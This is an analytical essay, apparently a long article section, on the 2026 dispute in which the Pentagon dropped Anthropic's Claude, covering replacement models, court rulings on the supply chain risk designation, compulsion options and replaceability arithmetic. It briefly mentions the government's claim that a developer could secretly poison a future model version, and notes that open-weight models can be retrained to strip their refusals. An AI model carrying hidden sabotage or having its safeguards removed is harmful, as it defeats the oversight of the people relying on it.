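Michael said in September that users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models with no operational impact, as Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. According to Clubic, a French technology site, Sankar named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as the replacements, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

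Both men knew the systems well, and both had reasons to be positive. Michael had led the negotiations that ended in the break. Palantir sells the platform, and Sankar attributes its commercial growth to the freedom to switch between models. Michael's comparison may also be unfair to Claude. Models improve so quickly that a new ChatGPT in September should beat a Claude from the previous winter, and he did not say which version of Claude the users had in mind. Measuring what the Pentagon lost would require comparing its new models with the Claude it could have had that September.

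The Pentagon asked 25 heavy AI users in five regional commands to try the alternatives, and those tests would be the best evidence on quality. The Star reports that the models responded differently to the same prompts, and that users got better results when they adapted their prompts to each model. Some users had expected to prefer Anthropic, but the official in charge met less resistance to the other models than the Pentagon had feared. This supports Michael to some extent. But the group was small, and the official would not share any scores or rankings. Users' willingness to try another model also doesn't show that they can do the job equally well with it.

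People who worked with the models in March were less satisfied. One contractor told Reuters that Claude "is the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Developers complained that they would lose agents they had built to search huge amounts of data. These complaints date from the first weeks of the transition, before most of the replacements had arrived, so they are better evidence of how hard it was to switch than of how the switch turned out.

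In September, an official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's setup. GenAI.mil did not let the official build agents or connect a model to an email inbox, and Claude would have had the same limits if the Pentagon had put it on that portal. Any company's model can lose much of its commercial usefulness before it reaches a soldier.

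Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University and a former defense official, told the BBC that the time the Pentagon needed to remove Claude showed that such systems "are not just plug and play". This contradicts the idea that users could have changed suppliers without much trouble. But Kahn did not claim that the replacements were worse, so her point is consistent with Michael's claim that users ended up satisfied.

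### Why models are easy to replace and systems are not

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier made the strongest general case for easy substitution in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026), published just after the break. They argue that frontier models are becoming a commodity, a product that several sellers offer at similar quality. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google overtake one another every few months. People who compare one developer's best model with a model ranked several places lower prefer the best one only about six times in ten, which Sanders and Schneier call a virtual tie.

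Their argument explains a lot of what happened. If the leaders change places every few months, a buyer who loses one will probably soon find another of similar quality. But a preference rate of six in ten is an average over many kinds of requests, most of them easy enough for any good model, so it can hide a large gap on the hard ones. Such a gap seems to have mattered with Mythos, and the Pentagon official who said in February that rivals were behind was talking about specialized government work, not ordinary chat.

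Sanders and Schneier also note that the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models. Even if every large American developer refused, the Pentagon would still have these models, because nobody can take back parameters that are already public. How much it would lose depends on how far the open-weight models trail the best proprietary models at a given task.

The commodity argument applies to models, but the Pentagon had to replace a model and everything that contractors and soldiers had built on it. To make that easier, Wei and Shu (2026) propose in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that the state own a layer of software between the models and their users. This layer would send each task to a suitable model, convert the answers into a common format, apply the military's own restrictions and keep a record of what happened. If a supplier withdrew, the military could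 connect another model to the same layer or continue for a while with a less capable one. They also suggest that buyers test whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

Wei and Shu have not built or tested the system they propose. The Pentagon's tests suggest that each model may need its own style of prompt. If so, someone would still have to rewrite and recheck the prompts whenever the military changed models, even if the answers came in a common format. Even so, a military that prepared this way would probably replace its next supplier much faster than it replaced Anthropic.

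### From one supplier to several

The Pentagon has since tried to avoid ever depending on one developer again. Michael recalls a "whoa moment" when defense leaders realized how indispensable Anthropic had become (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). In May he called it irresponsible to rely on any one partner, and in September he said depending on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute.

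Anthropic's refusal was only one cause of this change. The Pentagon had signed contracts with four developers in 2025, had planned to offer all their models on GenAI.mil, and was already negotiating with Anthropic's rivals about classified work before the break. It would probably have ended up with several suppliers anyway, but the dispute gave it a deadline.

The next developer that refuses on its own will therefore have less leverage than Anthropic had, because much of what made Claude hard to remove will be missing. If Google objected to some use in 2027, the Pentagon could move the work to models that it had already certified, that were already running on its networks, and that its users already knew.

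Having several suppliers doesn't help the Pentagon with a use that all of them refuse, unless it can rely on open-weight models. Such a shared refusal is plausible. Hours before the order against Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he shared Anthropic's "red lines", though OpenAI then signed its own deal, and people still dispute how strong the terms are.

The Pentagon has also become more dependent on Palantir. In March it reportedly made Maven a "program of record", which makes it easier to adopt across the military (Semafor, *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system*, 2026). Palantir can now switch between models from several developers, but the Pentagon would have great trouble replacing Palantir, so a refusal by Palantir would be far harder to work around than Anthropic's was. Such a refusal is very unlikely, given the views of Palantir's chief executive,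 Alexander Karp.

### The work that moved and the uses in dispute

The second premise eventually held for the military work that Claude was doing. The Pentagon found other models for intelligence analysis, planning and targeting support, and there is no public evidence that it is now worse at any of these tasks. But for much of 2026 it had no adequate substitute in place, so it kept using Claude, which it had banned.

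We can learn very little from this about fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, because Anthropic had never agreed to supply Claude for either. On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) said that, to the best of the company's knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. Anthropic could not see everything the military did with Claude, so it may have been mistaken. But if it was right, the work that moved to other models between March and October was work Anthropic had been willing to do. Michael's 90% is a share of that work, so it can't show whether OpenAI, Google or xAI would let the Pentagon use their models for what Anthropic refused, or whether those models would be reliable enough.

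The closest public evidence on autonomous weapons comes from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms that obey spoken commands. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that OpenAI joined a team in the contest before the break with Anthropic, and that xAI entered separately. OpenAI's models were to turn a person's spoken orders into digital instructions, a use OpenAI said its policy allowed. The developers who replaced Anthropic were therefore willing to work on autonomous drones, but translating an order is a much smaller role than choosing whom to attack.

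## How a government can compel or punish a supplier

If every developer refused some military use, and no open-weight model could do the job, the inevitability argument would rest on its third premise, that the state can compel a developer or build its own model. *Anthropic and Alignment*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, made an influential argument for the state's power in Stratechery a few days after Trump and Hegseth moved against Anthropic. Thompson începed from a comparison Amodei had made in January between selling advanced AI chips to China and selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If a private company developed nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the US military, Thompson wrote, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company. He argued that if AI matters as much as nuclear weapons, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the military,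 and no state will tolerate that. In his view, either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves the final decisions about its models to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

Thompson called Hegseth's measures extreme and did not want the government to destroy Anthropic, but he thought he was describing how power works. He opens his article by claiming that international law is "fake" because nobody can enforce it, and he expected a state to treat a defiant company much as strong states treat weak ones.

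Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, replied in late March that Thompson had moved from predicting how governments behave to justifying it. Powerful governments may well tend to crush companies that defy them, Wiblin argued, but that doesn't make it acceptable to do so or wrong for a company to resist. He also doubted that Thompson's theory explained what had happened. A government that believed private companies were building something like nuclear weapons would try to control the whole industry. It would ask Congress for new laws, worry about China stealing the designs, and try to keep AI researchers on its side. The US government had instead punished one company for rejecting the terms of a contract. By Thompson's logic, OpenAI and xAI were no less dangerous, even though they had offered the military looser terms.

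Wiblin's account of the government's motives fits the events of 2026 better than Thompson's does. But it does not refute Thompson's prediction, which was mostly about what a government would do if models became powerful enough to rival the military. Thompson said that current models obviously are not. By December, neither of the two outcomes he described had happened. Anthropic had not given in, and the government had neither destroyed it nor removed its chief executive.

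### Ending the contract, and the attempted boycott

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can stop buying. Nobody in the dispute denied that the Pentagon could do this, and Thompson acknowledged that one could see replacing Claude as the proper way for the dispute to end.

The Constitution limits this power a little, since the government generally may not drop a contractor just to punish it for speaking out. At a hearing before Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unlawful, though Lin thought the answer was obvious. But an official who wants to drop a supplier can nearly always cite another reason, and a disagreement about terms is a good one.

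Ending the contract would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years. Hegseth tried to do far more damage by announcing, in a post on 27 February, that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Anthropic rents its computing power from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all have military contracts, so Thompson thought the order would devastate the company if it took full effect. He also noted that the order seemed to go beyond the law, which covers only work done under government contracts.

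The government's lawyers later conceded that the order had no statutory basis and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant it. She refused, because the Pentagon could enforce the order without legal authority by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. The order was already frightening Anthropic's customers, and law firms had warned clients to reconsider their dealings with the company. Lin suspended the order with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, less than a month after it was issued.

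### Judge Lin's ruling

The formal supply chain risk designation rested on two statutes. Lawfare counted only one publicly reported use of either, in September 2025, before the government applied them to Anthropic. The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers similar acts by "any person" and ends its list with "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic won under the older statute and lost under the newer one, largely because of these differences in wording.

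Lin ruled on the 2010 statute on 27 August. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo by its negotiator, Emil Michael. He argued that Anthropic's restrictions amounted to a veto over operations, and that the company might disable or alter Claude during a battle. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot change or shut down a copy of Claude once that copy is running on a military system. The government did not contest this, but argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

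Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. Many software suppliers could in theory hide something harmful in an update, and in her view Anthropic differed from them only because it had questioned the Pentagon and publicly explained its refusal. She concluded that Congress had written the statute against covert sabotage, which does not include a company openly insisting on a contract term.

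She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The law required him to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his letters to the committees discussed none. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the under secretary for research, wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Lin also held that the failure to give Anthropic notice or a chance to respond violated due process.

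Lin applied a standard test in finding retaliation. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo listed the company's growing hostility in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. Anthropic had kept its two restrictions for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and cleared the company for top secret work. Nothing in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public.

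The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin pointed to another filing, in which the government said it feared tampering regardless of what the contract allowed. She inferred that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms. If she was right, the designation was a poor tool of compulsion, because a threat gives a company a reason to comply only if complying removes it. But in his February ultimatum, Hegseth had offered Anthropic a way to avoid punishment by complying. The government's lawyers may have come up with its later position for the lawsuit.

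Lin set the designation aside and later barred the government from reviving it. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion under the 2018 statute. The same three judges had refused to suspend the exclusion in April. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

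The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Katsas took it to mean arranging, operating or controlling something, for good or bad reasons. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so it controls how the product functions. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) recounts that Katsas considered this a certainty, while the law requires only a risk. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held them irrelevant. The majority could therefore accept that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive and still rule for the Pentagon, since the 2018 statute does not mention an adversary.

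The majority was also much more willing than Lin to accept Hegseth's other findings. According to the National Law Review, the majority agreed that he could cut ties with Anthropic outright instead of slowly reviewing each system that used Claude. Anthropic complained that the designation had branded it a threat to the nation. The judges doubted that this had done much harm, and thought that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have been just as damaging. They excused the lack of advance notice because the matter was urgent. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critique of the decision by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the judges pointed to the start of the Iran war within days of the break.

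The two courts' views on free speech are hard to reconcile. The majority found no causal connection between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion, because the Pentagon had tolerated that advocacy for years and kept seeking a deal after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI. Lin had concluded from the same negotiations that officials didn't believe their own warnings about sabotage. Each court may be partly right. Anthropic's refusal was probably enough to end the relationship, and its publicity probably made the punishment harsher than it would have been for a quiet refusal.

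Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that general words at the end of a list take their meaning from the specific words before them. A rule against "forging, stealing or otherwise altering" records, for example, would not naturally apply to a clerk who openly corrects a spelling mistake. Because "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage and malicious interference, Henderson thought it covered only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced, even in good faith, a lawful restriction officials disliked.

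Lawyers who advise contractors have given examples that support this warning. The National Law Review suggests that a software company could count as a risk because it can cut off a customer for not paying, or because it sends out updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer raises the case of a logistics company that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection. All frontier developers train their models to refuse some requests, so they all seem to be manipulating their products under the majority's definition. A defense secretary must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security and that milder measures won't be enough. But the majority reviewed those findings so leniently in Anthropic's case that the requirement may not protect other suppliers.

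In March Wiblin hoped that Anthropic would win a precedent to protect the whole industry from this kind of pressure. Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction the day after Wiblin recorded his reply. But since September the more important precedent has favored the government, and a developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms today is in a weaker legal position than Anthropic seemed to be in February.

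That could change again if the court grants Anthropic's request for a rehearing. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues in its 13 October petition that the majority extended a law aimed at hostile foreign actors "presumptively" to every government contractor. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the law's protections, that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's own due process decisions, and that the judges ignored plain evidence of retaliation. According to Foretek, the government answered that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance.

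Requests for a rehearing rarely succeed. This one has better odds than most, because the issue is new, one judge dissented, and a court in California reached conflicting findings. Morse bases his prediction that the court will grant one on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed pro-executive rulings. The court had not announced a decision by early December. Even a complete victory would not put Claude back on the Pentagon's networks, because the Pentagon has no duty to buy it again.

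### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic told Lin's court that if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It estimated the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company in alarm. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

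These are a plaintiff's estimates, although the government offered no evidence against them. Most of what they describe did not happen, because Lin's injunction quickly blocked the boycott and the order to civilian agencies. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was protecting the company by then. The D.C. Circuit's majority noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion, and by autumn the company was preparing to go public.

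The financial harm has therefore been small so far relative to the company's size. Anthropic had advantages that other developers might lack. Most of its customers were not military contractors, it could afford two major lawsuits at once, and a judge intervened within weeks. A startup that depended on the Pentagon for most of its income could easily have gone bankrupt while waiting for a ruling.

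Anthropic is still losing some business outside the Pentagon. The September ruling doesn't bar it from the rest of the federal government, as the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. But contractors can't use its products to perform Pentagon contracts, and it is often unclear which uses count. For example, the ban might or might not cover accounting software that runs on Claude. The National Law Review expects some companies to avoid the question by dropping Anthropic altogether.

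The government can also restrict whom a company sells to abroad. It applied export controls to two Anthropic models in June 2026. Such controls can require a company to get a license before sending a technology overseas, and sometimes before sharing it with foreign citizens inside the country. They can cost a developer a lot of money, but they can't give the military access to a model. They also aren't clear evidence of punishment, because a government might restrict any company's powerful model out of concern about foreign rivals.

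### The Defense Production Act

Of the tools Hegseth mentioned, only the Defense Production Act of 1950 could, at least in theory, have made Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Under the act, a company must fill the government's defense orders before any others. Anyone who willfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

Lin's detailed account of the dispute mentions the act only as a threat, and there is no public sign that the government has invoked it against Anthropic since.

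Whether it would have worked depends on what the government ordered. An order for the existing model without the two contractual restrictions would have had the best chance. But the regulations under the act generally let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government might have answered that "terms of sale" means things like price and delivery, or used its power under the same regulations to override the exception.

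The Pentagon hardly needed an order to try the forbidden uses. It already had Claude, and if it was willing to break its contract, it could have tried them without Anthropic's knowledge. Claude might have refused some of the requests. The Pentagon would also have been stuck with the versions it had, which would have become outdated quickly.

An order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused would have been harder to defend. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic did not sell a Claude without its safeguards. Anthropic could also have argued that a model's training expresses its developer's judgment, so forced retraining would be compelled speech under the First Amendment. The courts have not settled whether the act allows such an order.

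The government would have had the most trouble forcing Anthropic to keep building better models. It can order a company to perform a contract, but it can't stop the company's researchers from resigning, and it would struggle to prove that those who stayed were not doing their best. Hegseth's lawyers told Lin that AI models are opaque, and that a hostile supplier might hide flaws in a new version without the Pentagon detecting them. If that is a reason to exclude an unwilling Anthropic, it is at least as good a reason not to rely on models that Anthropic builds under duress.

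Amodei called Hegseth's two threats contradictory, since Hegseth treated Claude as a danger in one and as essential in the other, and Lin agreed that they were inconsistent. Strictly speaking, the threats are compatible, because a military's need for a product can be the reason it fears the company that makes it. But that fear is much harder to reconcile with a plan to force the company to make the next version.

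### Taking over a company, or doing without one

Thompson's prediction implies that the government would eventually take control of a company. American presidents can't easily do this alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them. Congress could nationalize an AI developer, but the Constitution would require the government to pay fair compensation. Buying Anthropic at a valuation of $900 billion would cost about 60% of the $1.5 trillion defense budget that the administration wants for next year.

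A Congress that really thought AI was as important as nuclear weapons might pay that much. The government would then own the computers, the existing models and the company's name, but it would still have to persuade the researchers to stay. Thompson's analogy is less helpful here because the atomic bomb came from a government project, so Washington never had to take it from a company whose staff might quit.

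The government could instead train its own frontier model. Even if Congress paid for the training site that the Pentagon wants, the government would have to hire people whom OpenAI, Google and Anthropic pay extremely well. It has not announced a model that competes with theirs.

Open-weight models are a more realistic way around a refusal. Anyone who has a model's parameters can train it further, including to remove its refusals, and the developer can't stop them. A license does little to prevent this. Chinese military researchers adapted Meta's Llama despite its license. A government doesn't need to compel anybody if an open-weight model does the task well enough, but it still depends on a developer's cooperation for tasks that require the very best model.

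In 2026 the US government found it much easier to punish a refusal than to overcome one. Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion in a social media post and defended it with four pages of reasoning, and half of his legal case survived. He never tried to force the company to deliver anything, and the Pentagon never got permission to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Compulsion might have worked, but the Pentagon had little need to try it while Anthropic kept supplying Claude. A government would have far more reason to try if a developer withdrew its model in wartime and there was no substitute, and the D.C. Circuit's deference to Hegseth suggests that some judges would allow it.

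## How much difference one refusal makes

The fourth step of the inevitability argument is that one developer's refusal doesn't change what the military can do. Even if a government can find another supplier or compel one, this step holds only if the government loses almost nothing by waiting for the substitute and then using it. A short calculation shows how large the loss could be.

Take one disputed use, such as letting a model choose targets without human approval, and suppose the military could start at once if the developer agreed. If the developer refuses, four numbers determine how much of that use the military loses:

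- *T* is the number of months considered.
- *s* is the chance that a substitute arrives at all, whether from a rival, from an open-weight model or by compulsion.
- *d* is the delay in months before it arrives.
- *q* is how much of the disputed use the substitute supports, relative to the developer that refused. It is below 1 if the substitute is worse or its supplier sets tighter limits, and above 1 if the supplier is less careful.

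If the developer agrees, the military gets *T* months of the use. If it refuses, the military gets *s* · *q* · (*T* − *d*) months on average. The use avoided is the difference:

*T* − *s* · *q* · (*T* − *d*)

Suppose *T* is 36 months, *s* is 0.95, *d* is 7 months and *q* is 0.95. The military then gets about 26.2 months of use instead of 36, so the refusal prevents about 9.8 months, or 27%. The wait accounts for seven of those months. The other 2.8 come from the small chance that no substitute arrives and from the substitute being slightly less useful.

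Someone can therefore accept nearly everything in the first three premises and still conclude that one refusal removes more than a quarter of the use over three years. Anyone who thinks the use would be beneficial, for example because it would save soldiers' lives, would count the 9.8 months as a reason not to refuse.

These numbers are only illustrative. Seven months is about how long the Pentagon took to replace Claude in general, and it kept using Claude during that time. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the disputed uses, where the delay could have been much shorter. Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety* noted reports that xAI had agreed, in the week of Hegseth's ultimatum, to let the military use Grok in classified settings without restrictions. If Grok was good enough for one of the disputed uses, *d* may have been only a month or two. If no model was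 good enough for that use, including Claude, then Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the military of anything.

Changing one number at a time shows how much depends on each assumption:

| Change from the example | Use avoided | Share of the period |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9.8 months | 27% |
| Delay of 1 month | 4.4 months | 12% |
| Delay of 18 months | 19.8 months | 55% |
| 50% chance of a substitute | 22.2 months | 62% |
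| Substitute supports 1.5 times as much | −5.3 months | −15% |
| Period of ten years | 18.0 months | 15% |

The delay matters less over a longer period. As the period grows, the share avoided approaches 1 − *s* · *q*, which is just under 10% here. People can therefore reasonably call a refusal important if they are thinking about the next two years, or nearly futile if they are thinking about the next few decades.

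The negative number in the table means that a refusal can increase the use it was meant to prevent. With the other numbers unchanged, the use avoided falls to zero when *q* is about 1.31, because a substitute that supports 31% more use makes up for the seven-month wait by the end of the third year. If *q* is higher, the military ends up with more of that use than if the developer had agreed.

A careless supplier could push *q* that high by training its model never to refuse, or by not objecting when the military expands the use. But *q* also depends on how well the model works, and a permissive but unreliable model might support less of the use. Evidence on quality is mixed even for the ordinary work that the Pentagon moved away from Claude.

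### Replaceability

People choosing a job face a smaller version of the same problem. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2014) imagines Sophie, who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity in the developing world. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone else, who might save nine. By taking the job, Sophie would then save one additional life a week. In the terms used above, the substitute is certain, there is no delay, and *q* is 0.9.

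MacAskill applied the same reasoning to jobs that do harm. If Sophie turns down a job as an engineer at a petrochemical company, someone else will take it, and the company will probably emit about as much carbon dioxide. If she takes it, she may find ways to cut emissions a little, and she can give much of her salary to charity. MacAskill included some work in the arms industry among the "morally controversial" careers to which this reasoning might apply, but he did not extend it to careers like drug dealing or contract killing. He also discussed a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which George is offered a job at a chemical weapons factory and knows that the person who would take it instead is much more zealous, so *q* is well above 1. Williams thought George still had a strong moral reason to refuse, one that did not depend on the effect on production.

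MacAskill acknowledged in a footnote that real replacement can be much more complicated. 80,000 Hours, the career-advice organization he helped found, later apologized in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) for making the idea sound too simple and for using the simple version as a partial defense of harmful jobs. One misuse described in the article is also the inference in the inevitability argument, that the harm I would do directly doesn't matter because someone else would do the work. The premise shows that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and even half of a great harm can be a great harm.

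The true effect of a refusal may not be small. When someone turns down a job, the employer may fail to fill it at the same salary, or may hire someone worse. Whoever takes the job also leaves other work undone, which somebody else may then leave their own job to do, and so on. Benjamin Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the "Iteration Effect". Measuring what the refusal changed would require adding up the differences along the whole chain. The same happens with companies. If OpenAI moves engineers to classified work that Anthropic would have done, they stop working on something else, which could make the world better or worse.

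In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Ben Kuhn concludes that in most practical circumstances the replaceability argument either fails or is impossible to assess. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that a refusal achieved nothing, or that it achieved a lot.

### Why replacement is usually partial

Economists can say something general about how much of a withdrawn supply others will replace. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) examines how many additional jobs result when one more person enters a labor market. In the standard model of supply and demand, the number is between zero and one, because the newcomer pushes wages down very slightly, so employers hire a bit more and a few other workers go elsewhere.

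In the same model, when one worker withdraws, wages rise slightly, which attracts some replacements but also leads employers to hire less. Let *D* be the number of jobs employers cut in response to a small rise in wages, and *S* the number of additional workers who come forward. Employment then falls by *D* / (*D* + *S*) for each worker who withdraws, which is half a job if employers and workers respond equally strongly. It hardly falls at all where the number of places is fixed, as with medical training in Britain. It may fall by nearly one job in highly specialized work where employers struggle to fill positions, though the ordinary market model doesn't fit such work well.

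An employer usually won't notice one missing worker. But if a thousand missing workers would change how many people an industry employs, some of them must make the difference, and each has on average a thousandth of the total effect. If a project is large, even a small chance that one person's refusal will lead a company to cancel it can be worth taking seriously.

There is also direct evidence that firms find it hard to replace people. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) studied 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in Germany. Deaths are useful to study because they remove workers for reasons unrelated to how many the firm wants. On average, the remaining colleagues' wages rose and they became more likely to stay. A death should have had little effect on them if firms could easily hire equivalent people, so the result implies that replacing experienced workers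 is expensive. In an earlier draft, Jäger found that firms hired fewer outsiders after a death when the outside market for the worker's occupation was thin.

### An engineer and a company

Few engineers can build frontier models, and fewer still also have a security clearance. The German evidence applies best to an engineer who resigns, since a firm loses less when someone declines an offer. But 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) argues that declining matters too. High salaries and fast hiring at these companies suggest that they are short of talented people. Whoever gets an offer is probably better at the job than the next candidate, and so would do more harm if the work is harmful.

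Suppose an engineer turns down a job on a team of 50 that adapts models for military use. The company has a 90% chance of filling the position, takes four months to do so, and gets someone 90% as productive. Over three years, the company can expect to lose about 10.1 months of work, or 28% of what the engineer would have done. That percentage is nearly the same as in the developer example, but it applies to much less work, and the team loses only about 0.6% of its total. An engineer who is hard to replace may therefore still make little difference by refusing.

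A company that refuses withdraws much more than a person who refuses, but its rivals can replace the quantity more easily. OpenAI can run another copy of a model for the Pentagon without hiring another team to build it, although it needs computing power and some support staff. The Pentagon is also unlikely to buy much less AI if the price rises. Suppose a 1% rise in price leads the military to buy 0.2% less and the remaining developers to offer 1.8% more. By the formula for partial replacement, only a tenth of what the refusing company withdrew then stays withdrawn. The economist's point is therefore weaker for models than for people.

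However, the standard model assumes many sellers of the same product, but there are only a few frontier developers, and their AI models and terms differ. A company's refusal matters mainly when rivals need time to replace it, offer a model that is worse for the disputed use, or set limits of their own. It can also influence other companies that are watching.

### When every supplier has to refuse

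If several adequate substitutes are ready, the military loses nothing unless every supplier refuses. Suppose one developer refuses a use, and three other suppliers each have an independent 20% chance of refusing it too. The chance that all three refuse is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so the developer's refusal would almost certainly not prevent the use.

Suppose the first refusal makes the others bolder and raises each one's chance of refusing to 50%. The chance that all three refuse becomes 12.5%. Over 36 months, the first refusal prevents an average of about 0.3 months of use if it influences nobody and 4.5 months if it has this influence. Nearly all of the effect therefore comes from the first company's influence on the others rather than from the supply it withheld.

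One refusal can probably encourage others. A government can punish one developer much more easily than four, so each additional refusal makes the next less dangerous. Employees at other companies can also point to the first refusal and ask why their employer won't do the same. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* argues that a person who takes a harmful job makes it more acceptable for others to take one, especially if that person is well known and is doing something unusual. Presumably a prominent refusal can make refusing more acceptable too.

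AI companies sometimes copy each other's restraint. In 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety commitments that grow stricter as its models become more capable. In its article on working at AI companies, 80,000 Hours says this seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which adopted similar policies within about a year. But neither had to give up a large customer, and governments were also asking developers for such policies, so this is only weak evidence that a rival would copy a refusal to sell.

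Two days before Hegseth's deadline, Just Security urged Google and OpenAI to side with Anthropic, arguing that the small number of frontier models gives developers leverage only if they act together. By then xAI had reportedly signed. If one supplier with a good enough model is certain to agree, the chance that all suppliers refuse is zero. An adequate open-weight model has the same effect. But if xAI's Grok was not good enough for some use, only two other refusals were needed, and the chance of getting both would have been 4% at first, or 25% if Anthropic's example had worked as supposed above.

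Assuming the companies decide independently is also unrealistic, because they face similar pressures and follow each other's behavior closely. If all three were certain to decide the same way, a 20% chance of refusal for each would mean a 20% chance that all refused, instead of 0.8%. An agreement among developers could therefore achieve far more than separate refusals, but competitors who agree not to sell to a customer may break antitrust law.

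One developer's refusal can fail to lead others to refuse because it makes agreeing more profitable for them. The Pentagon was offering Anthropic's rivals the privileged position that Claude had held on classified networks and the prospect of large, stable contracts. If these incentives lowered each rival's chance of refusing from 20% to 10%, the chance that all three refused would fall from 0.8% to 0.1%. Harsh punishment for the first refusal may discourage others even more. Just Security warned that if rivals took advantage of Anthropic's restraint, the Pentagon and other powerful customers would learn that pressure works. Suppliers might then find it harder to defend limits that nobody had previously challenged.

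### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts every month equally, but some months matter much more than others. Delaying a use until after a war, or until legislators have had time to regulate it, could be worth far more than an equally long delay at another time. But a delay mostly prevents use of the early models, and later ones may be more capable of whatever the refusing developer was worried about.

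The calculation also covers only the disputed use. A full account of what Anthropic's refusal did would include any loss of quality in the other work Claude had been doing and the costs to the company. People will disagree about whether worse intelligence analysis is a harm, just as they disagree about the disputed use.

A developer that agrees might also persuade the military to drop part of the disputed use. MacAskill gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who made munitions for the Nazis, deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. With the first example's numbers, a developer that stayed would have to prevent more than 27% of the disputed use to do better than one that refused. Schindler could limit the munitions he supplied because he controlled what his factories produced. Anthropic had no such control over the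 military's use of Claude and would have had to rely on persuasion, contract terms and the model's training.

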